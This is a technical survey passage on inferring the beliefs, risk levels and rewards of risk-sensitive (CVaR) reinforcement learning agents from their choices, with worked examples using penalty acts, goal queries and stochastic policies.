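Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, model a person as a learner who reacts differently to good and bad surprises. An ordinary reinforcement learner compares each reward, plus the estimated value of what follows, with its current estimate, and corrects that estimate in proportion to the difference. Their agent first passes the difference through a curve $v$, which can be steeper for losses than for gains. A gradient-based algorithm adjusts the curve's parameters to fit the observed behaviour. The user must choose the curve's functional form beforehand, and Singh and colleagues object that this is hard for a new application. They add that every gradient step requires solving for the agent's optimal policy, which takes a lot of computation in large environments.

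The same confusion between caution and pessimism arises in this model. One of the simplest curves multiplies good surprises by $1-\kappa$ and bad ones by $1+\kappa$. Suppose a loss has probability $p$ and otherwise nothing happens. The agent's estimate settles where the weighted surprises cancel out, and there the agent values the gamble as if the loss had probability

$$\frac{p(1+\kappa)}{p(1+\kappa)+(1-p)(1-\kappa)} .$$

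With $p=0.02$ and $\kappa=0.85$, this is about 0.2. An observer who assumes that the agent's belief matches the environment's $p$ will therefore infer that the agent is strongly loss-averse, with $\kappa=0.85$, even if it is risk-neutral and believes that $p=0.2$.

Ratliff and Mazumdar take the probabilities from the environment. One of their two test cases models ride-sharing passengers who respond to price changes, and they construct its transition probabilities and rewards from a company's data on prices and travel times. A passenger who overestimated the chance of a price rise could look more averse to losses than she is.

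An observer has more control if she sets the probabilities herself. In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023), the observer designs a series of environments and watches which action the agent picks in each. The agent's risk measure is a weighted mixture of CVaRs at different levels. The observer has a finite list of candidate pairs of risk measure and cost function, one of which is the agent's true pair.

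When only two costs are possible, an agent's choices don't show how cautious it is, because under every risk measure in the class, the better action is the one with the lower probability of the higher cost. Cheng and colleagues prove that with three or more possible costs, and under some technical conditions, any two candidate risk measures lead to different choices in some environment. For example, suppose one action costs 0.5 with probability 0.4, another costs 1 with probability 0.15, and both otherwise cost nothing. An agent that averages the worst fifth of outcomes evaluates the first at 0.5 and the second at 0.75, so it picks the first. An agent that averages the worst half evaluates them at 0.4 and 0.3, so it picks the second.

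After each answer, the observer calculates each candidate's regret, which is how much worse the agent's action was than the best available action if that candidate is correct. She then sets her confidence in each candidate proportional to $e^{-k\times\text{total regret}}$, where $k$ controls how quickly she learns. Finally, she picks the environment that best separates the two leading candidates, or one that separates candidates well on average.

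In simulations with 36 candidates and 500 possible environments, repeated 25 times, this procedure found the right candidate with either way of choosing questions. Randomly chosen questions also worked but took up to 5,000 rounds. In a version with repeated decisions, the observer also had to identify the agent's discount factor, and learned more slowly.

However, the guarantee depends on the list including the true risk measure. When Cheng and colleagues left it out, carefully chosen questions led the observer to settle on the nearest candidate and treat it as the truth, so high final confidence is not evidence that the list was complete.

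It also depends on the agent believing the probabilities the observer sets. In the example above, suppose the agent averages the worst half of outcomes but thinks the severe cost has a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.15. It then evaluates that action at 0.5, which is worse than 0.4, so it picks the moderate risk. The observer concludes that the agent averages the worst fifth. A person can read the odds on a questionnaire, but a trained policy has to learn new odds from experience and may learn them wrongly.

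### Inferring the reward with the risk level fixed

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a whole distribution of rewards for each action, instead of a single number. Their method works from a fixed set of demonstrations and repeats three updates. It fits a critic by quantile regression, as QR-DQN does. It then improves a policy for a fixed risk measure, which is CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ in the main experiments. Finally, it adjusts the reward distribution to reduce

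$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\max\left(0,\;F_E(z)-F_\pi(z)\right)dz ,$$

where $F_E(z)$ and $F_\pi(z)$ are the probabilities that the demonstrator's return and the policy's return are at most $z$. The integral is zero when the demonstrator is at least as likely as the policy to exceed every threshold. This asks more of the estimated rewards than the usual requirement that the demonstrator should do at least as well on average.

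The method was tested on a five-by-five gridworld with a reliable goal and a risky one, whose reward had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A risk-averse agent went to the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. The method located both goals from these demonstrations and inferred that the risky goal's reward had a high variance. A Bayesian method that matched only mean returns did not detect the variance.

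Inferring the variance an agent expects depends on assuming that the agent is cautious. At $\alpha=0.05$, an agent that maximises CVaR values a normally distributed reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 at about −1.06. An agent that maximises the mean would have the same reason to avoid the risky goal if it expected a reward of −1.06 from it.

Data other than the agent's choices can help check such an inference. Wu and colleagues applied their method to 159 sequences of mouse behaviour recorded with levels of dopamine, a brain chemical that carries reward-related signals. The average reward inferred for each transition correlated with average dopamine at about 0.3, and a skewed reward model matched the shape of the dopamine distribution better than the Bayesian method did. This support is modest, and it depends on dopamine being a measure of the reward the mice were pursuing.

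A robot simulation shows how little behaviour can reveal about the risk level. A running robot called HalfCheetah faced a 10 percent chance of a penalty of 70 whenever it went too fast, and a risk-averse expert provided ten demonstrations. Wu and colleagues then repeated the inference with different risk measures:

| Risk measure assumed | Average score of the resulting policy |
|---|---|
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.05$ | 3,540 |
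| CVaR, $\alpha=0.5$ | 3,384 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.9$ | 2,851 |
| Strongly risk-seeking (Wang measure) | 445 |

(Their main comparison gives 3,469 for what appears to be the first of these settings. The expert scored 3,540.) Wu and colleagues take the results as a sign that the method tolerates moderate errors in the assumed risk measure. The same results are a problem for identifying the agent. A tenfold increase in $\alpha$ lowered the score by about 4 percent, so good imitation is weak evidence for any particular level. If the inferred reward compensates for a wrong $\alpha$, it will be wrong too. In the icy yard, assuming a level of 0.05 when the true level is 0.1 halves the estimated crash penalty, from 20 to 10, and leaves the predicted routes unchanged.

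They do not claim to recover the one true reward, and they leave learning the risk measure from demonstrations to future work.

### What mistaken probabilities do to the estimated risk level

Of these methods, only the one by Singh and colleagues allows the agent's probabilities to differ from the true ones, and it does so by merging them with the risk attitude. The others assign any error in the agent's beliefs to something else. For a CVaR agent with a single rare loss of known size, the effect is easy to calculate. If the agent's probability is $p$ and the observer assumes $\hat p$, she will infer

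$$\hat\alpha=\alpha\,\frac{\hat p}{p}.$$

Suppose the true crash frequency is 0.02 and the observer assumes that the robot knows it. A robot with $\alpha=0.2$ that believes the frequency is 0.04 will appear to have $\alpha=0.1$, and one with $\alpha=0.1$ that believes it is 0.01 will appear to have $\alpha=0.2$. If the robot is risk-neutral and believes the frequency is 0.01, the formula gives $\hat\alpha=2$, which is impossible for CVaR, and the observer will probably conclude that the robot seeks risk.

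These errors matter most when the agent learns something new. If the robot sees thousands more crossings, a mistaken belief should move towards the true frequency, while $\alpha$ will stay where the designer set it. An observer who has mistaken a pessimistic belief for a cautious $\alpha$ will expect the robot to keep avoiding the yard after it learns that the yard is safe.

### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

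Some inverse methods estimate the agent's beliefs about transitions. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), by Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine, uses tasks with known rewards to infer a person's mistaken model of how a system responds to her controls. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Ran Wei and colleagues, estimates the reward and the expert's model of the dynamics together, starting from a prior assumption about how accurate that model is.

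Both methods model agents that seek a high average reward and sometimes act imperfectly, so neither handles CVaR. Wu and colleagues list the 2023 method among those that do not infer a risk-aware policy.

A joint method of this kind would have to explain the robot's caution in some other way. If the prior strongly favours accurate beliefs, the method will keep the crash probability at 0.02 and raise the estimated loss to 200. If the prior allows inaccurate beliefs but holds the loss near 20, the method will raise the probability to 0.2. Both answers fit the robot's routes, so which one the method returns depends on the prior.

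Adding $\alpha$ as a parameter would let the method represent the right answer but would not help identify that answer from the same routes. The method would also need choices in which the bad outcomes occur in different events, and some way to determine the size of the losses, such as choices between outcomes that are guaranteed.

The table assumes that the agent applies CVaR to a single decision and that the observer can choose which acts to offer.

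| Known | What the observer can infer | What stays open | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk level and reward | Belief: the probabilities of events rarer than $\alpha$ | How the remaining probability divides among commoner events, unless she can split them | Penalty acts |
| Belief and reward | Risk level, from a loss on a single event rarer than $\alpha$ | Only an upper limit on $\alpha$ if every event she can use is commoner than that | Cheng and colleagues (with candidate cost functions); Ratliff and Mazumdar (for a different risk model) |
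| Belief and risk level | Reward, apart from its zero point and unit | Rewards that never affect the tail | Wu and colleagues |
| Reward only | Both belief and risk level, if she can split every event into pieces rarer than $\alpha$ | Otherwise, often only ratios such as $p/\alpha$ | Singh and colleagues (as a merged envelope) |

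## Designing choices that test a trained policy

An observer who knows an agent's risk level and reward can use penalty acts to measure the agent's beliefs about rare events. A person could read the terms of such an act and respond, but most trained policies can't, because their input doesn't describe those terms.

### Fixed rewards and fixed menus

If an experimenter multiplies the penalty for crashes by ten after the delivery robot has finished training, the robot keeps choosing the same routes because its learned values are tied to the old rewards. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, point out that this makes it hard to separate what such an agent has learned about the world from what it values. In their example, a maze with one goal and no randomness, the value of each position depends only on its distance from the goal. From the agent's values,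 one can therefore tell whether a move brings it closer to the goal, but not which of two equally distant positions the move leads to.

The robot also has only a few actions in each environment state, and the observer sees only its favourite. If there are five actions, one choice settles four of the ten pairwise comparisons. An observer who can block actions can find the rest, because a robot that can't take its favourite will take its second choice. She should block an action for one step only, since the critic's estimates assume that every action will be available later. Even a full ranking may reveal little. At the depot door, it shows only whether the short route is worth more or less than 6, and so whether $p/\alpha$ is below or above 0.2, where $p$ is the probability that the ice would give way.

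### Ways of making new offers

If the observer can reset the robot to states of her choice, she can use the different menus that the environment already contains. Suppose crossing the yard returns 10 or −10 from every door, but the detour is longer from some doors. A robot that crosses where the detour returns 4 and goes round where it returns 6 must assign crossing a value between 4 and 6. At $\alpha=0.1$, this puts $p$ between 0.02 and 0.03. The inference assumes the robot has the same belief about the ice at both doors. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the return distributions the critic has learned at different doors need not imply the same probability. If the robot maximises static CVaR, the observer also has to set its running total.

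If the robot trained in many randomly generated yards and sees a map of each, she can instead lengthen the detour a little at a time. She then has to assume that the robot reads the new map correctly and that the change doesn't affect its belief about the ice, as it might if the longer detour went round a building that shades the yard. She should also stay within the range of layouts used in training, because the robot's choices outside it may reflect extrapolation errors. Good performance across that range would also be informative. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that any agent that performs well under a wide enough family of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it.

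Some policies take a description of the reward or goal as an extra input, so the observer can write the penalty act. This assumes that the agent trained on enough different rewards to understand the offer, and that its beliefs don't change with the reward it is given. Letcher and colleagues calculate how many rewards are needed to determine a single transition model if the observer can read the agent's mean values for each one. In a finite environment with randomness, almost any set of rewards is enough if it has at least as many rewards as the environment has states. If each action has at most $N$ possible results and the observer knows which they are, $N-1$ rewards are enough, so one reward is enough for an icy yard with two possible results. But in some environments with four or more states, no single reward is enough, even if the observer has the values for every policy and every discount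 factor. Choices reveal less than values do, so an observer who sees only choices will usually need more rewards.

Retraining the agent with changed rewards allows the widest range of acts, but the observer then measures the belief of a new agent. A robot that trains with a harsher crash penalty will cross less often, observe less of the ice, and perhaps end up with a worse estimate of $p$. The observer can reduce this problem by training the new robot on the old one's recorded transitions and recalculating only the rewards.

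There is some evidence that agents with different rewards can learn similar models. Letcher and colleagues trained two agents on MountainCar, where a car must build up enough speed to climb a hill. One agent had goals for the car's position and the other for its velocity. The models of the car's motion extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other, in mean squared error, than to the true motion. However, MountainCar involves no chance, so the experiment doesn't show that agents with different rewards also learn similar beliefs about probabilities.

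With some agents, the observer can vary the risk level instead of the offer. For example, an operator can change the $\alpha$ that IQN uses to pick actions without retraining it. At the depot door, the robot crosses if $\alpha$ is above $5p$, so if it starts to cross when $\alpha$ rises past 0.125, then $p$ is 0.025. This works for a single decision, but in longer tasks the critic's estimates also depend on the $\alpha$ that picked the later actions during training.

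### Finding the switching point

Suppose an observer knows $\alpha$ and can make the agent new offers. To find the agent's probability $P(A)$ for an event $A$, where $P(A) < \alpha$, she offers a choice between a sure loss of $c$ and a penalty act that costs 1 if $A$ occurs. The agent values the penalty act at $-P(A)/\alpha$, so it switches from the sure loss to the penalty act when $c$ rises past $P(A)/\alpha$.

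1. Start with $c=0.5$, halfway between 0 and 1.
2. If the agent takes the penalty act, the switching point is below $c$. If it takes the sure loss, the switching point is above $c$.
3. Set $c$ to the middle of the remaining range and repeat.
4. Multiply the switching point by $\alpha$ to get $P(A)$.

For example, suppose $P(A)$ is 0.03 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the agent values the penalty act at −0.3. It chooses the penalty act over a sure loss of 0.5, accepts a sure loss of 0.25, and chooses the penalty act over sure losses of 0.375 and 0.3125. After three more offers, at about 0.281, 0.297 and 0.305, the observer knows the switching point is between 0.297 and 0.305, so $P(A)$ is between 0.0297 and 0.0305. Seven halvings always narrow the range of $c$ to 1/128, which gives $P(A)$ to within 0.0008 when $\alpha=0.1$.

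If the agent accepts every sure loss, including the last one of 0.99, then $P(A)$ is at least about $\alpha$. The observer then has to divide $A$ into rarer events and measure each one.

The penalty should be the only uncertain part of the return. If the episode continues with other risks, the agent judges the penalty together with those risks, and the formula no longer holds. If the penalty comes ten steps after the sure loss and the discount factor is 0.99, the penalty counts for only 0.904 of its value, so the observer has to divide her result by 0.904. For a static agent, she should make the offer at the start of an episode, when the agent still applies its original $\alpha$.

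The critic also limits the precision. At $\alpha=0.1$, even a perfectly trained QR-DQN agent with 200 outputs can value the penalty act only at multiples of 0.05. Five halvings are enough to identify the multiple, and further offers add no information.

### Either-or goals

Many policies let an operator set a goal, such as a place to reach, but not how much reward to give up to avoid a risk. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show in *General agents contain world models* that such a policy's choices between goals can still reveal transition probabilities.

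They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its transition probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent's policy is deterministic and has a failure rate of at most $\delta$, meaning its chance of achieving a goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and the goal's depth is the number of sub-goals.

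Suppose the observer wants to know $p$, the probability that action $a$ in environment state $s$ leads to $s'$. She asks the agent to achieve either of these goals:

- Take action $a$ now. Then return to $s$ and try $a$ there, $N$ times in all, reaching $s'$ at most $k$ times.
- Take a different action $b$ now. Then make the same $N$ attempts, reaching $s'$ more than $k$ times.

The agent's first action shows which goal it is pursuing. Since it can always return to $s$, its best chance of achieving either goal depends only on $p$ and follows from the binomial distribution. Increasing $k$ makes "at most $k$" easier to achieve and "more than $k$" harder, so an optimal agent switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches the median number of successes, which is about $Np$. With $p=0.3$ and $N=100$, the chance of at most 29 successes is 0.46 and of at most 30 is 0.55, so the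 agent switches at $k=30$.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. The $N$ attempts make a goal of depth $n=2N+1$, and the theorem states that the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

With $p=0.3$ and 100 attempts, the maximum error is 0.046 for an agent that never does worse than the optimum and 0.065 for an agent with a failure rate of one half. When $p$ is 0.01, the maximum error is about 0.01 even for an optimal agent, which is as large as the probability itself. Either-or goals are therefore least reliable for rare events, which penalty acts measure best.

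According to the formula, an observer can make the error as small as she likes by setting deeper goals, as long as the failure rate stays below 1. But in practice, the failure rate may rise with depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic policies that use only the goal and the current environment state. They prove that unless such a policy is optimal, no failure rate below 1 holds for goals of every depth. They recommend testing one transition at a time, on goals that the agent handles well.

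### Goals that end after one step

The theorem fails for an agent that handles only goals it must achieve with its next move. To choose optimally, this agent only needs to know which action is most likely to reach the target. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices put no limits on the transition probabilities. A choice doesn't show whether the agent preferred the action or was indifferent, so the observer can't rule out that every action had the same chance of reaching the target. Any choice would then be optimal, whether that chance was 1 percent or 99 percent.

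With penalty acts, an observer can measure a probability from single decisions by varying the sure loss in small steps. A goal has only two outcomes, success and failure, so the observer has to get the small steps from repeated attempts, much as Savage got them from repeated coin tosses.

### The experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. The agent learned a transition model from a record of random actions and used it to plan. The researchers varied the length of the record from 500 to 10,000 steps and trained ten agents for each length.

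The test used simpler goals than those in the proof. The agent had to choose between reaching $s'$ on every one of $N$ attempts and missing it on every one of $k$ attempts. If $p$ is the probability of reaching $s'$ on one attempt, these outcomes have probabilities $p^N$ and $(1-p)^k$. With $p=0.6$ and $N=10$, the agent prefers five misses to ten successes, but prefers ten successes to six misses. The observer then takes the midpoint, $k=5.5$, and solves $p^{10}=(1-p)^{5.5}$ to get $p \approx 0.60$.

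The table shows some of the average errors in the recovered probabilities, for different maximum goal depths.

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of the agents. The queries still recovered fairly accurate models. The error was lower for agents that could handle deeper goals at a low average failure rate, roughly as the formula would predict.

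Increasing goal depth beyond 50 hardly reduced the error, while giving the agents more experience reduced it a great deal. Most of the remaining error therefore probably came from the agents' own models, not from the queries. If so, the queries would accurately recover the agents' beliefs, including the mistaken ones. But Richens and colleagues compared their estimates only with the true probabilities, not with the agents' learned models. They also tested only agents with an explicit transition model, which QR-DQN and IQN do not have.

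### Competence in place of Savage's axioms

Savage's theorem lets us attribute a belief to any agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms, whether or not the belief is true. Richens and colleagues remark that one could perhaps fit a belief and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random. Their theorem concerns the true probabilities, which they can recover because they assume that the agent is competent. Suppose an agent believes that $p$ is 0.3 when it is 0.5. Given a choice between at most 40 and more than 40 successes in 100 attempts, it pursues "at most 40", which has a true probability of 0.03. The alternative has a probability of 0.97, so the agent's failure rate must be at least 0.97. An agent with a much lower failure rate cannot have acted on a belief this wrong.

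An observer who suspects that the agent is mistaken needs a different version, which Richens and colleagues provide. It assumes that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model of the world, and the queries then recover that model with the same limit on the error. This version requires only the agent's top choice for each goal, rather than the complete ranking that Savage requires. But it assumes from the start that the agent has a probabilistic model and tries to maximise its chance of success, and a cautious agent may not try to maximise that chance.

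### The same goals with a CVaR agent

Suppose the agent earns 1 for achieving the goal and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and maximises static CVaR. A goal that succeeds with probability $q$ is then worth $1-(1-q)/\alpha$ if $q$ is above $1-\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. If $\alpha$ is at least 1/2, the agent still switches goals at the median. If $\alpha$ is below 1/2, the agent is indifferent whenever both goals have a success probability of $1-\alpha$ or less. This includes the median, which the query is meant to find, because each goal succeeds about half the time there.

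The table gives the values for $p=0.3$, $N=100$ and $\alpha=0.1$.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Value of "at most $k$" | Value of "more than $k$" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.076 | 0 | 0.24 | More than 23 |
| 24 | 0.114 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 30 | 0.549 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 35 | 0.884 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 36 | 0.920 | 0.20 | 0 | At most 36 |

The agent could switch at any value of $k$ from 24 to 36, so dividing the switching point by 100 gives an estimate anywhere between 0.24 and 0.36. In general, the width of this interval is about

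$$2z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

where $z$ is the standard normal quantile at $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.1$, $z$ is 1.28 and the width is 0.12. An agent that maximised its chance of success would let the observer find $p$ to within about 0.01 with the same 100 attempts. The CVaR agent would need about 10,000 attempts for similar precision.

The theorem still holds for this agent in a weaker form. If the agent picks one of the two goals, that goal's success probability is at least $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the other's, and the proof uses only this bound. For these queries, the agent is therefore equivalent to one with a failure rate of $(1-2\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.89 at $\alpha=0.1$. The formula then gives a maximum error of 0.14, which is correct but looser than the interval above.

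Some queries that work better for ordinary agents reveal nothing about a CVaR agent with $\alpha=0.1$, which values a goal at 0 unless its probability of success is above 0.9. Lu and colleagues ask the agent to choose between exactly $r$ and exactly $r+1$ successes. An optimal agent prefers $r+1$ when $p$ is above $(r+1)/(N+1)$, so its choices locate $p$ very precisely. But with $p=0.3$ and 100 attempts, even the most likely number of successes has a probability of only 0.087, so the CVaR agent values every such goal at 0. The goals from the experiment with 20 states have the same defect. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses similar goals to reduce the number of tasks that the agent has to handle, and extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. But a single miss has a probability of only 0.7 when $p=0.3$,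 so the CVaR agent would be indifferent between all of these goals too.

### What the agent does at ties

An observer who uses either-or goals must assume at least that a CVaR agent picks one of the two goals when it is indifferent. This isn't guaranteed, because a third action that made failure certain would also be worth 0.

If the agent breaks ties in favour of the higher chance of success, it switches at the median and the observer gets the full precision of the original method. If it always takes the tied action that comes first in its code, she can ask every question twice, swapping the roles of $a$ and $b$ the second time. In the example, the agent switches at $k=24$ in one version and $k=36$ in the other, so she finds both ends of the tied range. In a trained network, small errors in the learned quantiles will usually break the ties, perhaps in a different direction for each $k$.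 Repeated halving is then unsafe, because it assumes that the agent switches only once. The observer should instead try every $k$ and look for the range in which the choices become erratic.

Ties cause more trouble if the agent follows the greedy CVaR rule, since they can occur at every step. Suppose $p=0.3$, $\alpha=0.1$, and the agent gives up whenever it is indifferent. If success depends on the last attempt, the chance of success is at most 0.7, so continuing is worth 0 and the agent gives up. So it also gives up one attempt earlier unless success is already certain, and so on back to the start. The agent therefore values both goals at 0 for every $k$ from 0 to 99, and we can't infer anything about $p$ from its choices. A nested CVaR agent values both goals at 0 however it breaks ties, because it treats the worst result of each attempt as certain.

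If a static agent accepts payments as well as goals, the observer can avoid the ties by offering it one goal at a time against a small sure payment, such as 0.01. In the example, the agent prefers the payment to "at most $k$" until $k$ reaches 36. If the observer knows that $\alpha$ is 0.1, she can conclude that $p$ is between about 0.296 and 0.306. She can also use this method to measure a probability that is too large for a simple penalty act, without having to divide the event into rarer ones.

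She can find $\alpha$ the same way. When she offers "more than $k$" against the payment, the agent stops choosing the goal at $k=24$. She can then estimate $p$ at about 0.30 from the midpoint of 24 and 36, and $\alpha$ at about 0.1 from the distance between them.

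## Inferring beliefs when actions are random

An observer who searches for a switching point assumes that the agent always chooses the same action in the same situation, except perhaps at a tie, but many trained policies don't. Starting from the same door with the same map, the delivery robot may cross the icy yard nine times out of ten and go round it the tenth time. The observer then has to work with how often the agent chooses each action. These frequencies can reveal more than a single choice because they may show how strongly the agent prefers an action, but their meaning depends on what makes the agent random.

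To measure how often an agent takes each action in a given environment state, an observer has to put the agent in that state many times. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) points out that this is rarely practical with one person, so researchers usually average over many people. It is easy with a simulator, an advantage that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls "simulator omnipotence".

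### Exploration

An epsilon-greedy agent takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$, so that it keeps trying alternatives, and otherwise takes the action it values most. With $n$ actions, the choice probabilities are

$$\Pr(\text{best action})=1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{n},\qquad \Pr(\text{any other action})=\frac{\varepsilon}{n}.$$

With four actions and $\varepsilon=0.05$, an $\varepsilon$-greedy agent takes its highest-valued action with probability 0.9625 and each of the others with probability 0.0125. These probabilities stay the same whether the best action's value exceeds the next by 0.01 or by 10, and however much the other three differ in value. An observer can therefore infer from the action frequencies only which action the agent ranks first.

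This kind of noise is easy to deal with. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and there are two actions, the agent gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time. An observer who halves the range seven times would then get seven right answers only 70 percent of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 95 percent.

Exploration doesn't directly change the values that QR-DQN and IQN learn, because their training targets assume that the agent will take its preferred action at the next step. An exploring robot may therefore crash more often than its critic predicts, even if the critic is right about the ice.

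### Softmax policies and the temperature

A softmax policy favours better actions in proportion to an exponential of their value:

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta V(a')}} .$$

Here $V(a)$ is the action's CVaR, and the temperature parameter $\beta$ sets how closely the choices follow the values. At $\beta=0$ every action is equally likely, and at large $\beta$ the agent almost always takes the best one. Entropy-regularised training, which rewards the agent for being unpredictable, gives the same formula for a single decision, because the softmax policy maximises the average value plus $1/\beta$ times the entropy, $-\sum_a\Pr(a)\ln\Pr(a)$.

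The log-odds of two actions (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) equal $\beta$ times the difference between their values. For two penalty acts that cost $L$ if $A$ or $B$ occurs, with both events rarer than $\alpha$, this gives

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{penalty on }A)}{\Pr(\text{penalty on }B)}=\frac{\beta L\,\bigl(P(B)-P(A)\bigr)}{\alpha}.$$

With $L=1$, $P(A)=0.03$, $P(B)=0.05$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=5$, the log-odds are 1, so the agent picks the penalty on $A$ 73 percent of the time. An agent with $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=10$ does the same, and so does a risk-neutral one with $\beta=50$. Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ enter the formula only as the ratio $\beta/\alpha$, a very cautious agent with noisy choices can have the same choice probabilities as a less cautious agent with less noisy ones. Changing $L$ doesn't help tell the three agents apart, because it changes their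 log-odds equally.

The observer can learn $\beta$ from choices between sure losses. If one loss is larger by $d$, the log-odds of choosing the smaller one are $\beta d$, which doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs or caution. Once she knows $\beta$, she can measure a probability cap by repeating a single offer. The log-odds of choosing a sure loss of $c$ over a unit penalty act on $A$ are $\beta\,(P(A)/\alpha-c)$. At $\beta=5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, 400 repetitions of an offer near even odds give $P(A)$ with a standard error of about 0.002. If she doesn't know $\beta$, she can look for the sure loss that the agent takes half the time, because that loss equals $P(A)/\alpha$ at any temperature. To find $\alpha$, she still needs to divide the common events into rare ones, as with a deterministic agent.

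In longer tasks, an observer can mistake an entropy bonus for a belief. A step with four equally good actions adds a bonus of $\ln 4/\beta$, which is 0.28 at $\beta=5$, while a step with only one action adds nothing. At $\alpha=0.1$, a robot that counts the bonus as part of its return will value a route with one four-action step as if its chance of a unit loss were 2.8 percentage points lower. An observer who overlooks the bonus may conclude that the robot considers routes with many options safer.

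### How IQN's sampling makes choices random

IQN approximates CVaR by sampling. At each decision it draws $K$ quantile levels at random between 0 and $\alpha$ and takes the action whose quantiles at those levels have the highest average. Dabney and colleagues used $K=32$ in all their experiments and reported that performance did not seem sensitive to $K$. But an observer must account for this randomness, because new levels can produce a different action in the same environment state.

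Say one action is worth 0.02 more than another, a single sampled quantile of either has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the agent draws 32 levels separately for each action. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt{2/32}=0.075$. By the normal approximation, the agent picks the better action with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.02}{0.075}\right)\approx 0.61,$$

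where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The observer would need about 175 repetitions to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing this from a coin flip at the 5 percent level (two-sided).

The formula in the IQN paper uses the same sampled levels for every action, which makes choices much more consistent. Quantiles rise with the level, so a draw of unusually high or low levels shifts both actions' averages in the same direction. If the two actions' quantiles have a correlation of 0.9 across levels, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 0.024. The agent then picks the better action about 80 percent of the time, and about 20 repetitions are enough. If one action has the higher quantile at every level, an agent that uses the same samples for both actions always picks it, while an agent that samples separately for each action sometimes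 picks the other.

Sharing makes no difference when one option is a sure loss, because a sure loss has the same quantile at every level. In the next table, the critic is perfectly trained. With $P(A)=0.03$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a unit penalty act on $A$ is worth −0.3.

| Sure loss offered | Choice under exact CVaR | How often IQN takes the sure loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Sure loss | 89% |
| 0.26 | Sure loss | 66% |
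| 0.30 | Tie | 50% |
| 0.35 | Penalty act | 23% |
| 0.40 | Penalty act | 13% |

The observer can calculate the cap from any one of these frequencies. The number of sampled levels that fall below $P(A)$ follows a binomial distribution with 32 draws and a success probability equal to the cap. She can read the number of draws from the code, so she has no temperature to estimate. With 400 repetitions of the middle offer, she can estimate $P(A)$ with a standard error of about 0.0005.

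But the most frequent choice isn't always the one with the higher CVaR. Suppose $P(A)$ is 0.001, so that the penalty act is worth −0.01, and the alternative is a sure loss of 0.005. By CVaR the agent should take the sure loss. But in 72 percent of decisions, none of the 32 levels falls below 0.001, so the agent estimates no loss from the penalty act and takes it. In the rest, the penalty act looks at least three times as bad as it is. An observer who relied on the most frequent choice would conclude that $P(A)$ is below 0.0005.

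Equal frequencies don't prove indifference either. If $P(A)$ is about 0.0021, the agent takes the same sure loss half the time, although the penalty act's CVaR is more than four times as bad as that loss.

### Habits

Some agents tend to repeat their last action. In a softmax model with two actions, this habit adds a constant $\kappa$ to the log-odds of whichever action came last. If the values alone give action $a$ log-odds of 0.4 and $\kappa$ is 1, the agent picks $a$ 80 percent of the time after $a$ and 35 percent of the time after $b$. Over many choices, it picks $a$ 64 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without the habit. The observer can remove the effect by calculating the log-odds separately after each action, here 1.4 and −0.6, and averaging them.

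This correction is harder when the values change from one trial to the next, because the agent may have had good reason to repeat an action. Gagne and Dayan faced this problem when they reanalyzed the two-stage gambling task. On each of 200 trials, a participant chose between two options, each of which usually led to a different second stage. The participant then chose again for a reward whose probability drifted over time. The model estimated a mean and a variance for each option and used a softmax to convert CVaR into choice probabilities. It also included a habit term for the first choice.

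The mean-only model, which fixes $\alpha$ at 1, also included the habit term, so modelling habits alone did not reveal risk aversion. Risk aversion appeared when CVaR was added to the model. The mean-only model had wrongly attributed some people's caution to habit or slow learning. These people tended to avoid options they had rarely tried, which were also the options they were most uncertain about.

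A simulation supports this explanation. Gagne and Dayan generated choices from a cautious agent with no habit, fitted the mean-only model to them, and found an apparent habit. But the CVaR model fitted the human data worse without its habit term, so caution did not explain all the repetition in those data.

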